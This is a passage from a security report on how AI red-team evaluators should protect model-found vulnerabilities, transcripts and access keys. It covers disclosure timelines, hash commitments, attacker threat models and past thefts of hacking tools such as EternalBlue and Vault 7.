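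These caveats matter for judging how dangerous the models are, but less for storing the transcripts. The router mistake is useless outside the range, but a new technique against ordinary business software might work wherever that software runs. Testers who use a range without planted flaws can't know beforehand which kind of result they will get, so someone has to sort the findings before anyone shares the logs.

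### Coordinated disclosure

Locking up a zero-day protects nobody from the next person who finds it. The lasting remedy is a fix, and security researchers have a customary way of obtaining one, called coordinated disclosure. It has four steps:

1. Confirm. The finder reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and checks that nobody has already fixed it. Anthropic pays six outside firms to do most of this.
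2. Notify. The finder privately sends the maker a report, with instructions for reproducing the flaw and, where possible, a suggested fix.
3. Wait. The maker writes and releases the fix while the finder keeps quiet.
4. Publish. The finder announces the flaw so that users know to update. Full technical details usually come later, because they would help attackers against users who haven't yet installed the fix.

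Finders and software makers most often disagree about how long the finder should wait before publishing a vulnerability. Without a deadline, the maker can ignore the report indefinitely, but publishing after a missed deadline exposes users who have done nothing wrong. The industry's convention has been 90 days.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, departs from that convention by shortening the wait before disclosure for any flaw reported from 1 January 2027. The details are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline.

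| | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wait before publishing | 90 days | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | No fixed period; usually needs the maker's consent |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| If the maker doesn't answer | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May tell the public or a government cyber agency |
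| Full technical details after a fix | 45 days later | 30 days later | No fixed period |

Anthropic may extend its deadline by 14 days if the vendor is close to a fix. OpenAI's flexible timeline helps vendors whose flaws are hard to fix, but it gives outsiders no date after which they can call a fix overdue.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that when one model can find a flaw, somebody else running another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing this more often but gives no rate, and the risk of waiting longer depends heavily on that rate. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw, the chance over three months is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% over one month. If the monthly chance is only 1%, the figures are about 3% and 1%, so the longer wait adds little risk.

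But publishing an unfixed flaw makes it almost certain that attackers will learn of it. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it gets makers to fix flaws sooner, or if users can protect themselves once they know about them. Anthropic sends a candidate fix where it can and expects models to speed up fixing as well as finding flaws, though experience in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this.

### More findings than anyone can fix

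On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked first. To Anthropic's knowledge, the maintainers had fixed 629 flaws.

Based on a rough comparison of these figures with those from May, the list of candidates grew by about 90 a day, while maintainers released at most three or four fixes a day. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but neither seems likely to explain such a large difference.

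Fixing vulnerabilities is slow because people do most of the work. Somebody has to understand the report, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a new version. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This is considerate, but it moves part of the backlog from the maintainers' inboxes to Anthropic's own files, where no deadline applies, because the deadline runs only from the date a report is sent. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed, 1,862 had gone to maintainers by November. That left up to 4,147 unreported, though that number includes duplicates and flaws that others had already found.

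This backlog would save a thief the work of separating real flaws from false reports, much as a file of graded biology answers would save them from checking which answers are right. It also includes instructions for reproducing the flaws. Most of them are still unfixed, and a flaw in a widely shared library may expose thousands of networks to attack at once. Intruders have stolen software companies' databases of unfixed bugs before.

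The material is also spread across many organisations and people. The six review firms hold some of it, as do the maintainers, who may be volunteers reading reports in a personal email account. Glasswing's partners hold findings about their own products. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes a later change that loosened the sharing rules, which should help defenders outside the programme but also creates more copies.

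The backlog of unpatched flaws is probably worth most to attackers who lack the best models. An attacker with unrestricted use of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might not bother to steal it, because the model could find flaws for little money. AISI's run cost only $168, but it had the safeguards off, and most attackers don't have that kind of access. The best downloadable models are still some months behind, although unauthorised users did reach Mythos Preview in 2026. Stealing the backlog would also save an attacker the work of checking the flaws, which Anthropic describes as the slowest part of its own process. The backlog will become less valuable to attackers as the best models spread, but keeping it secret will also protect users less, because more people will be able to find the same flaws themselves.

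### Proving a discovery without revealing it

Someone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret for months may lose the credit to somebody who publishes first. Outsiders also can't check a company's claim that it has found thousands of flaws it can't yet show. A cryptographic commitment helps with both problems.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" produces a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string, or to find a second text that produces the same string.

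Suppose that Larkfield finds a flaw in a file-sharing program:

1. On 3 March it writes its report, adds a long random number at the end, and posts the hash of the whole text on a public page.
2. It sends the report privately to the maker.
3. On 20 April another team announces the same flaw.
4. On 10 May, after the fix, Larkfield publishes the report together with the random number. Anyone can hash the text and compare the result with the string from March. If the two match, Larkfield had that exact report on 3 March.

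The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the report was one line naming one of 680 projects and one of 20 types of flaw could hash all 13,600 combinations in less than a second and see which one matched.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of 7,349 commitments. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each is the hash of a document that includes the project's name, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The document is too long and specific for anyone to guess. It contains a hash of the demonstration exploit instead of the exploit itself, so Anthropic can later publish the report and still withhold the exploit. At first the ledger shows only the document's hash and a date. It adds the severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name when the disclosure window closes.

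A commitment does not protect the report itself from theft. It also does not prove that the flaw is real or that the finder was first, since someone else may have found it earlier and kept quiet. A dishonest finder could commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the one that proved correct. Anthropic's ledger makes that harder because it keeps every hash and marks the ones Anthropic has withdrawn.

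The commitment date on the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared there, so a sceptic would do better to rely on a saved copy of the page. A spy who saw a cluster of new entries rated critical on the ledger would learn that the files were worth stealing that month, though not which software they concerned.

Outsiders have used the ledger to check whether Anthropic keeps to its own deadlines. In June, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit undisclosed and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue for disclosure and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

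### Flaws that stay open for years

Disclosure deadlines depend on makers writing a fix within weeks and users installing it soon afterwards. Neither can be relied on for industrial equipment, which operators may run for decades and can't simply switch off for an update. Models are now finding flaws in this equipment too. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) reported in November on newly discovered flaws in embedded software, the programs built into devices, including some in critical infrastructure. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), contributed by the equipment maker Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a vulnerability with the months a utility needs to recover.

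Suppose Larkfield's model finds a flaw in a controller that runs the pumps at 240 water plants. The maker releases a fix, but each plant can install it only during its yearly shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year. After a month, only 20 plants have installed it. If Larkfield published full details then, attackers could use them against the other 220.

Under its policy, Anthropic agrees on a timetable with the maker when software is hard to update, and it may hold back the technical details for longer. But somebody else may find the flaw during the year of waiting. In the meantime, plants can disconnect the controller from the internet, restrict which computers may send it commands, and watch for unusual traffic. Their engineers will only do this if they know something is wrong, but the flaw probably won't stay secret if 240 plants are told about it.

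A common compromise is to publish a warning that names the product and the protective steps but leaves out how to exploit the flaw. This worked better when a skilled person needed weeks to find the flaw from such a warning. An attacker with a capable model may now be able to find it with little more than the product's name.

Some flaws cannot be fixed by a single manufacturer. Anthropic has reported that Claude can find mathematical weaknesses in encryption algorithms, as well as mistakes in the programs that use them. If a weakness lies in a published standard, every product that follows the standard may share it, and manufacturers cannot adopt a replacement until the engineers responsible for the standard agree on one. An evaluator that finds such a weakness may have to guard the report for years, but it can delete the working exploit once the people preparing the fix have their own copy.

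## Who would target an AI red team, and why

A threat model lists who might attack an organisation, what each attacker wants, and how they would probably try to get it. For an AI red team, part of this list comes from documented attacks and part is inferred from motives, because few evaluators have published accounts of who has tried to steal from them.

### Thieves who resell access

Developers charge for every answer a model gives, so a thief can profit from a stolen API key by selling access to it at a discount. Buyers also avoid giving the developer their name or location. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mentioned "illegal API resellers" as one reason AI-assisted hacking has become cheap (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the resellers' customers are therefore hackers, who may use the models to look for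 more keys.

Such a thief may not care whose key he takes. METR suspects that whoever stole its key in March 2026 had been searching lists of newly registered websites for badly built AI tools. The hackers who probed METR's systems in May were more selective, and seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. They tried passwords leaked from other sites, scanned METR's new web services, and sent its staff phishing messages, which are meant to trick people into giving up a login or running malicious software.

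Stolen API keys from evaluators are useful to resellers because evaluators use models in large, irregular bursts, which can hide a thief's traffic. A key to an unreleased model might sell for more, but selling it would be riskier because a developer that notices strange requests may have only a few organisations to check.

### Hobbyists after unreleased models

Some people want to use a model before anyone else, for fun or for status in an online group. They need a login or the web address of a test system, and a contractor's account may be the easiest way to get either. Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so such attempts can succeed.

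Hobbyists may intend no harm, but they tend to share what they find. Once twenty people in a group chat have seen a key, its owner can no longer assume that all of them only want to play with it.

### Criminals and terrorists who want help

A criminal who wants a model's help without its safeguards could use a helpful-only key, a new universal jailbreak or a file of unfixed software flaws. A terrorist group interested in biology would gain most from graded transcripts. The report that Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models suggests at least one such group wants this help. There is no public evidence that any of them has targeted an evaluator. A group would have to know that the evaluator existed and what it held, and attacking a public model is usually simpler.

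They are more likely to get the material second-hand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief who can't use a stolen technique may sell it to somebody who can. The same is true of a biology file. A burglar looking for API keys might copy a whole folder, find the transcripts later, and offer them to strangers.

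### Competitors

A rival developer would want different things, starting with the hidden chain of thought. Developers can train a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which costs much less than discovering the same methods independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the techniques that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models using about a tenth of the computing power. A few hundred stolen transcripts would have limited use for training, but a key that gives access to hidden reasoning would let a rival generate as many transcripts as the account allowed.

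Rivals could also use test results and plans. METR puts a developer's release dates, training methods and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, above the outputs of private models. A company that knew a competitor's launch date and the new model's test scores could time its own announcement accordingly.

No AI company is publicly known to have broken into an evaluator to steal a competitor's information. A company caught doing so would face lawsuits and possibly prosecution, and there are safer ways to get the same information, such as hiring the evaluator's staff. A competitor that uses the same evaluator may also receive the information by accident.

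### Intelligence services

A spy agency might want almost anything an evaluator holds. It could use unfixed flaws to break into other countries' networks, and test results to judge how far a foreign company has progressed. Even a staff list could help it decide whom to approach.

Spies have been targeting AI specialists for some years. *Security Brief*, from the security firm Proofpoint, describes a May 2024 campaign by a group the firm calls UNK_SweetSpecter. The group wrote from a free email account about an AI tool, asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and attached a compressed file named "some problems". Opening the file's contents displayed a harmless document while installing SugarGh0st, which records keystrokes and sends stolen data to its operators. Fewer than ten people appear to have received the message, and all seemed to be directly connected to one leading American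 AI organisation.

Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The security firm Cisco Talos had suggested that SugarGh0st's operators spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no other evidence for the attribution and couldn't confidently tie the campaign to a government's aims.

By 2026 the approach had become more patient. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) covers a series of phishing campaigns that July by TA419, a group it describes as aligned with China. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, gives the sequence:

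1. From 8 July the group sent harmless emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later of the foreign-policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker.
2. The emails invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls. Neither existed.
3. When somebody replied, the group sent a link that led, through several other addresses, to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service.

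The group also posed as an Anthropic employee (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) adds that Proofpoint had watched TA419 try to steal passwords from American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least 2025. Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has long denied cyberespionage. The recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people, according to Deccan Chronicle's version of the same report (2026).

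None of this proves that spies have attacked a red team. The people TA419 targeted in 2026 worked on regulation, export controls and national strategy, and Proofpoint did not name the AI organisation in the 2024 case. But evaluators belong to the same professional circles. Their senior staff routinely receive invitations to advisory committees, and an evaluator with a contract at Anthropic expects emails from Anthropic employees containing login links.

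### RAND's five classes of attacker

How strong the defences need to be depends on attackers' resources as well as who they are. Security planners often use a scale from a RAND (2024) study of how to protect model weights, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The scale groups attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

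| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, working for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, working for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
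| OC4 | 100 specialists, working for a year with state support | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum and describe operations, so the same agency can appear at several levels. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. An evaluator with access to four leading developers' models might well be a target of an OC4 operation but is much less likely to be a target of an OC5 one.

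An agency also has no reason to spend $10 million if an email will work. Proofpoint said the 2024 campaign used no technically sophisticated malware, and an OC2 hacker could make a fake login page. A small evaluator that couldn't survive a determined OC4 operation can still stop much of what spies have actually sent to AI experts. For example, login keys that work only on the real website would make a fake OneDrive page useless for stealing passwords.

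The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five classes to "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These resemble an evaluator's secrets more closely than weights do, because they are short and people talk about them. An OC1 attacker, who can't copy terabytes of weights unnoticed, can overhear a phone call about an insight. The study identifies 44 methods of attack. The experts consulted for it rated spying through people, and weaknesses in the target's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers of every class.

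An evaluator's position is worse in one respect, because anybody with an account can try a stolen jailbreak, while using a stolen training method takes computers and engineers.

A nonprofit of Larkfield's size can reasonably expect to stop most attacks of the first two classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the necessary measures as security basics and good industry practice that place little burden on daily work. Resisting OC3 also requires formal grading of data, separated networks, checks on suppliers, and a programme for spotting dangerous insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect frontier developers to manage this, but an organisation of ten people cannot spare the staff. Larkfield could aim for OC3 protection on one small store of its most dangerous material and accept a lower standard elsewhere.

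Against attackers at OC4 and above, the study envisions isolated, shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication, some of which may need a state's help. No small nonprofit can provide all this by itself. If it has something that a leading intelligence agency would spend $10 million to get, its best protection is to get rid of it.

### How AI has changed the price of an attack

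RAND defined its classes before AI agents could do much of the work of an attack. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September.

The NCSC attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for red teaming that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Compared with a human attacker, these frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. The most prominent, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

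Small organisations used to have some protection because they were rarely worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $2,000 of a hacker's time and has a 1% chance of success. It is profitable only if the stolen material is worth more than $200,000. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, that threshold falls to $2,000. These figures are invented, but the NCSC describes the same effect when it says that a forgotten key "which might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes".

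Attackers can also do more with the budgets in RAND's table than they once could. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardened network had a median cost of $168, so an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five attempts, but only if the attacker could get the model with its safeguards off. Still, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* says Anthropic has found attackers once considered unskilled working at the level of far more capable ones. The law firm cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become the best sign of how dangerous they are. If so, the number of people in an operation will become a less and less reliable measure of its strength.

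The attacks the NCSC had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough for defenders to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agency warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, so the motives of thieves, rivals and spies should stay much the same even as their methods improve.

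### Insiders

RAND places insiders in the same category, OC3, as criminal syndicates. A single employee has far less money and technical skill than a syndicate but starts with access to the files, and RAND judged that defending well against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have very different reasons for disclosing material, and a measure that stops one may have no effect on another.

An employee who steals for money knows which files are valuable and hopes to keep his job, so he has to copy them without anybody noticing. The evidence for this kind of theft comes from neighbouring industries. For example, a manager at Trenchant, a maker of hacking tools, sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. Limits on downloads, logs that a second person reads, and a rule that no one can open the most dangerous files alone raise the chance of catching such a thief.

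Someone who leaks out of conscience may accept that risk. Suppose a Larkfield tester believes that a client is about to release a dangerous model and has pressed Larkfield to soften its report. Logs will identify her afterwards, but they won't stop her if she has already decided to resign. She is less likely to go to a journalist if she can take the matter to Larkfield's board or a government body and expect an answer. Storing the conclusions separately from the hazardous details also helps. She wants the public to know that the model failed its test, but if that finding is in the same document as laboratory advice that works, she may release both.

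Careless people leak information without realizing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard casual conversations, conference talks and social events as major risks that technical controls alone can't address. Careless talk is more likely to expose a secret that fits in a sentence, such as a launch date or the idea behind a jailbreak, than a large set of transcripts. The remedies are to tell fewer people, be specific about what is confidential, and make it easy to admit a slip. If an evaluator punishes slips as if they were theft, people will report fewer of them, and it will lose chances to cancel a key or warn a client in time.

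### Whether evaluators are worth attacking

A sceptic could say that this exaggerates the danger, because a competent thief would target the developer, which has the weights, the training code and far more transcripts than any evaluator.

A thief who wants a model's weights has more reason to target the developer, because evaluators seldom receive them. But an evaluator's private test questions, its comparisons between rival models, and any transcripts that the developer agreed not to store may exist nowhere else. Developers and evaluators both have other material, such as access to an unreleased model. A thief who wants something that several organisations have will prefer the one with the weakest defences, even if it holds little else.

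A developer's expensive security does little to protect a file once less secure organizations also have copies. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a contractor who grades answers each have a copy, and their chances of losing it in a given year are 2%, 10% and 15%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85), or about 25%. Halving the developer's risk lowers the total only to 24%, while halving the contractor's lowers it to 18%.

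Past leaks fit this pattern. According to RAND's 2024 study, a leading model had leaked irretrievably once, or arguably twice. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief*, from a British technology-law society, describes the same tactic in other industries, where attackers reach a larger company through the weakest link in its supply chain.

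Attackers have less reason to target an evaluator whose access is more limited than the developer's. The evaluator's key may expire after a month or allow only a small number of requests, and the developer can cancel it as soon as someone notices a theft.

Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had caught up with frontier models in offensive cyber work, which would leave thieves little reason to steal access to closed ones. He may be right about routine crime, but for the hardest attacks a few months' difference between models can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over AISI's hardened network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

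An evaluator's appeal to thieves depends largely on the access it accepts. One that tests public models through ordinary accounts has little that a thief couldn't buy, apart from free computing time. If the same evaluator accepts a key to a helpful-only version of an unreleased model, it becomes one of very few places outside the developer where anybody could steal such a key.

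## What thefts of conventional hacking tools show

Organisations that write or collect hacking tools had to store dangerous material long before AI evaluators did, and thieves have taken some of it. Five losses are documented well enough to compare. The victims were a security company, two American intelligence agencies, a browser maker, and a defence contractor.

### FireEye's red-team tools

FireEye was an American security company whose red team broke into clients' networks, with permission, to show where the defences were weak. Over more than 15 years, the team had built up a collection of scripts, scanners and larger attack programs. FireEye (2020) described some as public tools it had altered to get past basic detection, and others as its own work. It had already given away many of the tools, and none contained a zero-day.

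A state-backed group stole FireEye's tools. FireEye later found that the group had broken in by altering routine updates to SolarWinds's network-management software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye did not date the theft in its announcement of 8 December 2020, but the altered updates had been going out since the spring, so the group may have been inside for months. FireEye's chief executive later said that staff became suspicious when they noticed a second phone registered to approve logins to an employee's account.

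FireEye didn't know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. When it announced the theft, it also released more than 300 countermeasures, according to a company statement quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked*. These were mainly signatures, patterns that let security software recognise a particular tool. For example, a rule for the program YARA searches files for fragments of a tool's code, and a rule for Snort looks for the tool's traffic on a network. FireEye also listed the known software flaws that its tools exploited, so that other organisations could install the fixes.

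FireEye said it had seen no one use the tools. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also reported no known misuse. Both statements date from soon after the announcement, but nobody has publicly traced a major attack to the tools since. The intruders seemed more interested in information about FireEye's government customers than in the tools.

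### The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published

The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) had exploits that it used for spying. The most notorious, EternalBlue, attacked a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It could take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online. Nobody has publicly established how the NSA lost them. American courts have convicted a contractor and an employee of taking NSA files home, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group.

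It is also unknown how long the NSA took to notice the theft. The newest files in the first batch were dated 2013, so someone may have copied them up to three years before they appeared. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, five months before the first leak. That group may have reconstructed the tools from an NSA attack instead of getting them from the thief. An agency risks this kind of reconstruction whenever it uses an exploit.

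The NSA has not published an account of its response to the theft. According to the Washington Post, the agency told Microsoft about the Windows flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which exploits the flaw, a month later.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like another extortion program but permanently destroyed data, starting in Ukraine and spreading to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. The New York Times, in a passage Schneier reproduces, put the cost of destructive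 attacks with the NSA's tools at more than $10 billion. The tools weren't responsible for all of that cost, because NotPetya also spread using passwords it found on infected machines.

### The CIA's Vault 7 files

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote programs for breaking into phones, computers and internet-connected televisions. It kept them on a separate development network, which held source code, user guides, backups, and a "Gold" folder with the finished version of every tool.

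Joshua Schulte, a programmer there, had also been an administrator of one of the servers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* sets out how he took the files in 2016:

1. In March, after a dispute with a colleague, managers moved him to another branch and removed him from a project.
2. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself back control of the project. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of all developers' administrator rights to another division.
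3. Before he lost those rights, he secretly opened an administrator session on a server. It stayed open afterwards.
4. On the evening of 20 April, when the other developers had left, he used the session to restore his access and copy the backups. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer. The CIA found out ten and a half months later, on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them.

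The CIA's internal review, the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), called daily security in the unit "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, nothing effectively controlled the use of removable drives, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The unit had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments that only some staff could open. Because the network did not monitor user activity, the reviewers could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The public learned of these findings in 2020, when Sen. Ron Wyden obtained a redacted copy that prosecutors had used as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

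Before the leak, the CIA unit had not prepared "mitigation packages", the review's term for plans and materials to limit the damage if the unit's tools became public. The reviewers recommended separating the tools, the people and the knowledge from one another, and allowing access only to those who needed it.

WikiLeaks released material 26 times between March and November 2017. In the first seven months it published mostly guides and internal documents, with only a little source code, which may be why no outbreak like WannaCry followed. The theft still cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and operations at risk, according to the Justice Department. The agency also had to shut down some intelligence operations, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. At Schulte's sentencing, the judge said, "We will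 likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024). The 40-year sentence also covered his possession of child sexual abuse images.

### Mozilla's private bug reports

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks its software bugs in a database called Bugzilla. Anyone can read most of it, but Mozilla restricts reports of security flaws until they are no longer dangerous. These reports resemble an AI evaluator's findings more closely than the NSA's exploits do, because people wrote them to get the flaws fixed.

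Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains that the intruder got in with a password that a privileged user had apparently reused on another website that was later breached. Mozilla discovered the intrusion in August 2015. The earliest access it could confirm was in September 2014, and there were signs of access a year before that, so the intrusion went unnoticed for at least eleven months and perhaps nearly two years.

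Bugzilla's logs showed exactly which reports the intruder had opened, and when. There were 185:

| Reports opened | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricted for reasons other than software security | 110 |
| Minor security flaws | 22 |
| Severe flaws already fixed when the intruder read about them | 43 |
| Severe flaws not yet fixed | 10 |

Mozilla fixed two of those ten within a week of the intruder reading the report and five more within 36 days. The other three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days.

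Mozilla closed the account, told the police, and announced the theft on 4 September (Mozilla, 2015). By then it had released a version of Firefox that fixed all the flaws. It required everyone with access to security reports to change their password and use two-factor authentication. It also gave fewer people that access and let each of them see less.

Mozilla believes the intruder used one of the ten open flaws. Attackers exploited it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site, until Mozilla fixed it on 6 August. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the others.

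The theft might have done more harm a year or two earlier. In *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud*, a Mozilla engineer's account, bholley (2016) writes that the intruder had searched for one family of flaws, called "confused deputy" flaws, in which an untrusted program tricks a trusted one into misusing its powers. Mozilla had spent the year to October 2014 redesigning Firefox to get rid of the whole family. Many of the stolen reports therefore described attacks that no longer worked, and variations on them would probably have failed too.

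### Exploits sold from inside Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days and turns them into exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to become Trenchant's general manager.

Williams stole from the company's secure network between April 2022 and August 2025. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes written contracts under which a Russian broker would pay him for each exploit and for technical support. The broker was Operation Zero, which advertises to customers including the Russian government. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days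 to Russian Buyer* that Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Trenchant learned of the theft from the FBI, which told the company in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. By then Williams had been stealing for about two and a half years.

The company put Williams in charge of its internal investigation, and one of his subordinates lost his job as a result. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports the man's account that he worked on iPhone software and had no access to the Chrome exploits the company suspected him of leaking. Williams kept stealing for another ten months, even after FBI agents interviewed him. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.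 CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing.

The financial harm is less certain than official announcements suggest. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the company's loss as $35 million. According to Zetter, Williams had told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much, and prosecutors then held him to that estimate. The judge ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million in addition to an earlier $1.3 million. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed.

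What happened to the exploits is even less clear. The US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams found out that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code. A US attorney said buyers had "likely used" the exploits against many victims, but did not name any. Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the products least likely to do harm.

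In 2026 researchers found criminals using Coruna, an advanced kit for hacking iPhones. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. No official has confirmed this or linked Coruna to Williams's sales. Either way, the kit shows how long an exploit can stay useful. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that most, and possibly all, of the flaws the kit uses have been fixed, but that it can still break into iPhones running software from 2019 to 2023.

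### Why FireEye's loss did so little harm

FireEye and the NSA were each among the best in their fields, and each had a large set of working attack tools stolen. The NSA's loss contributed to billions of dollars of damage, while FireEye's led to no known attack. FireEye responded quickly and openly, but that may not be why the outcomes differed.

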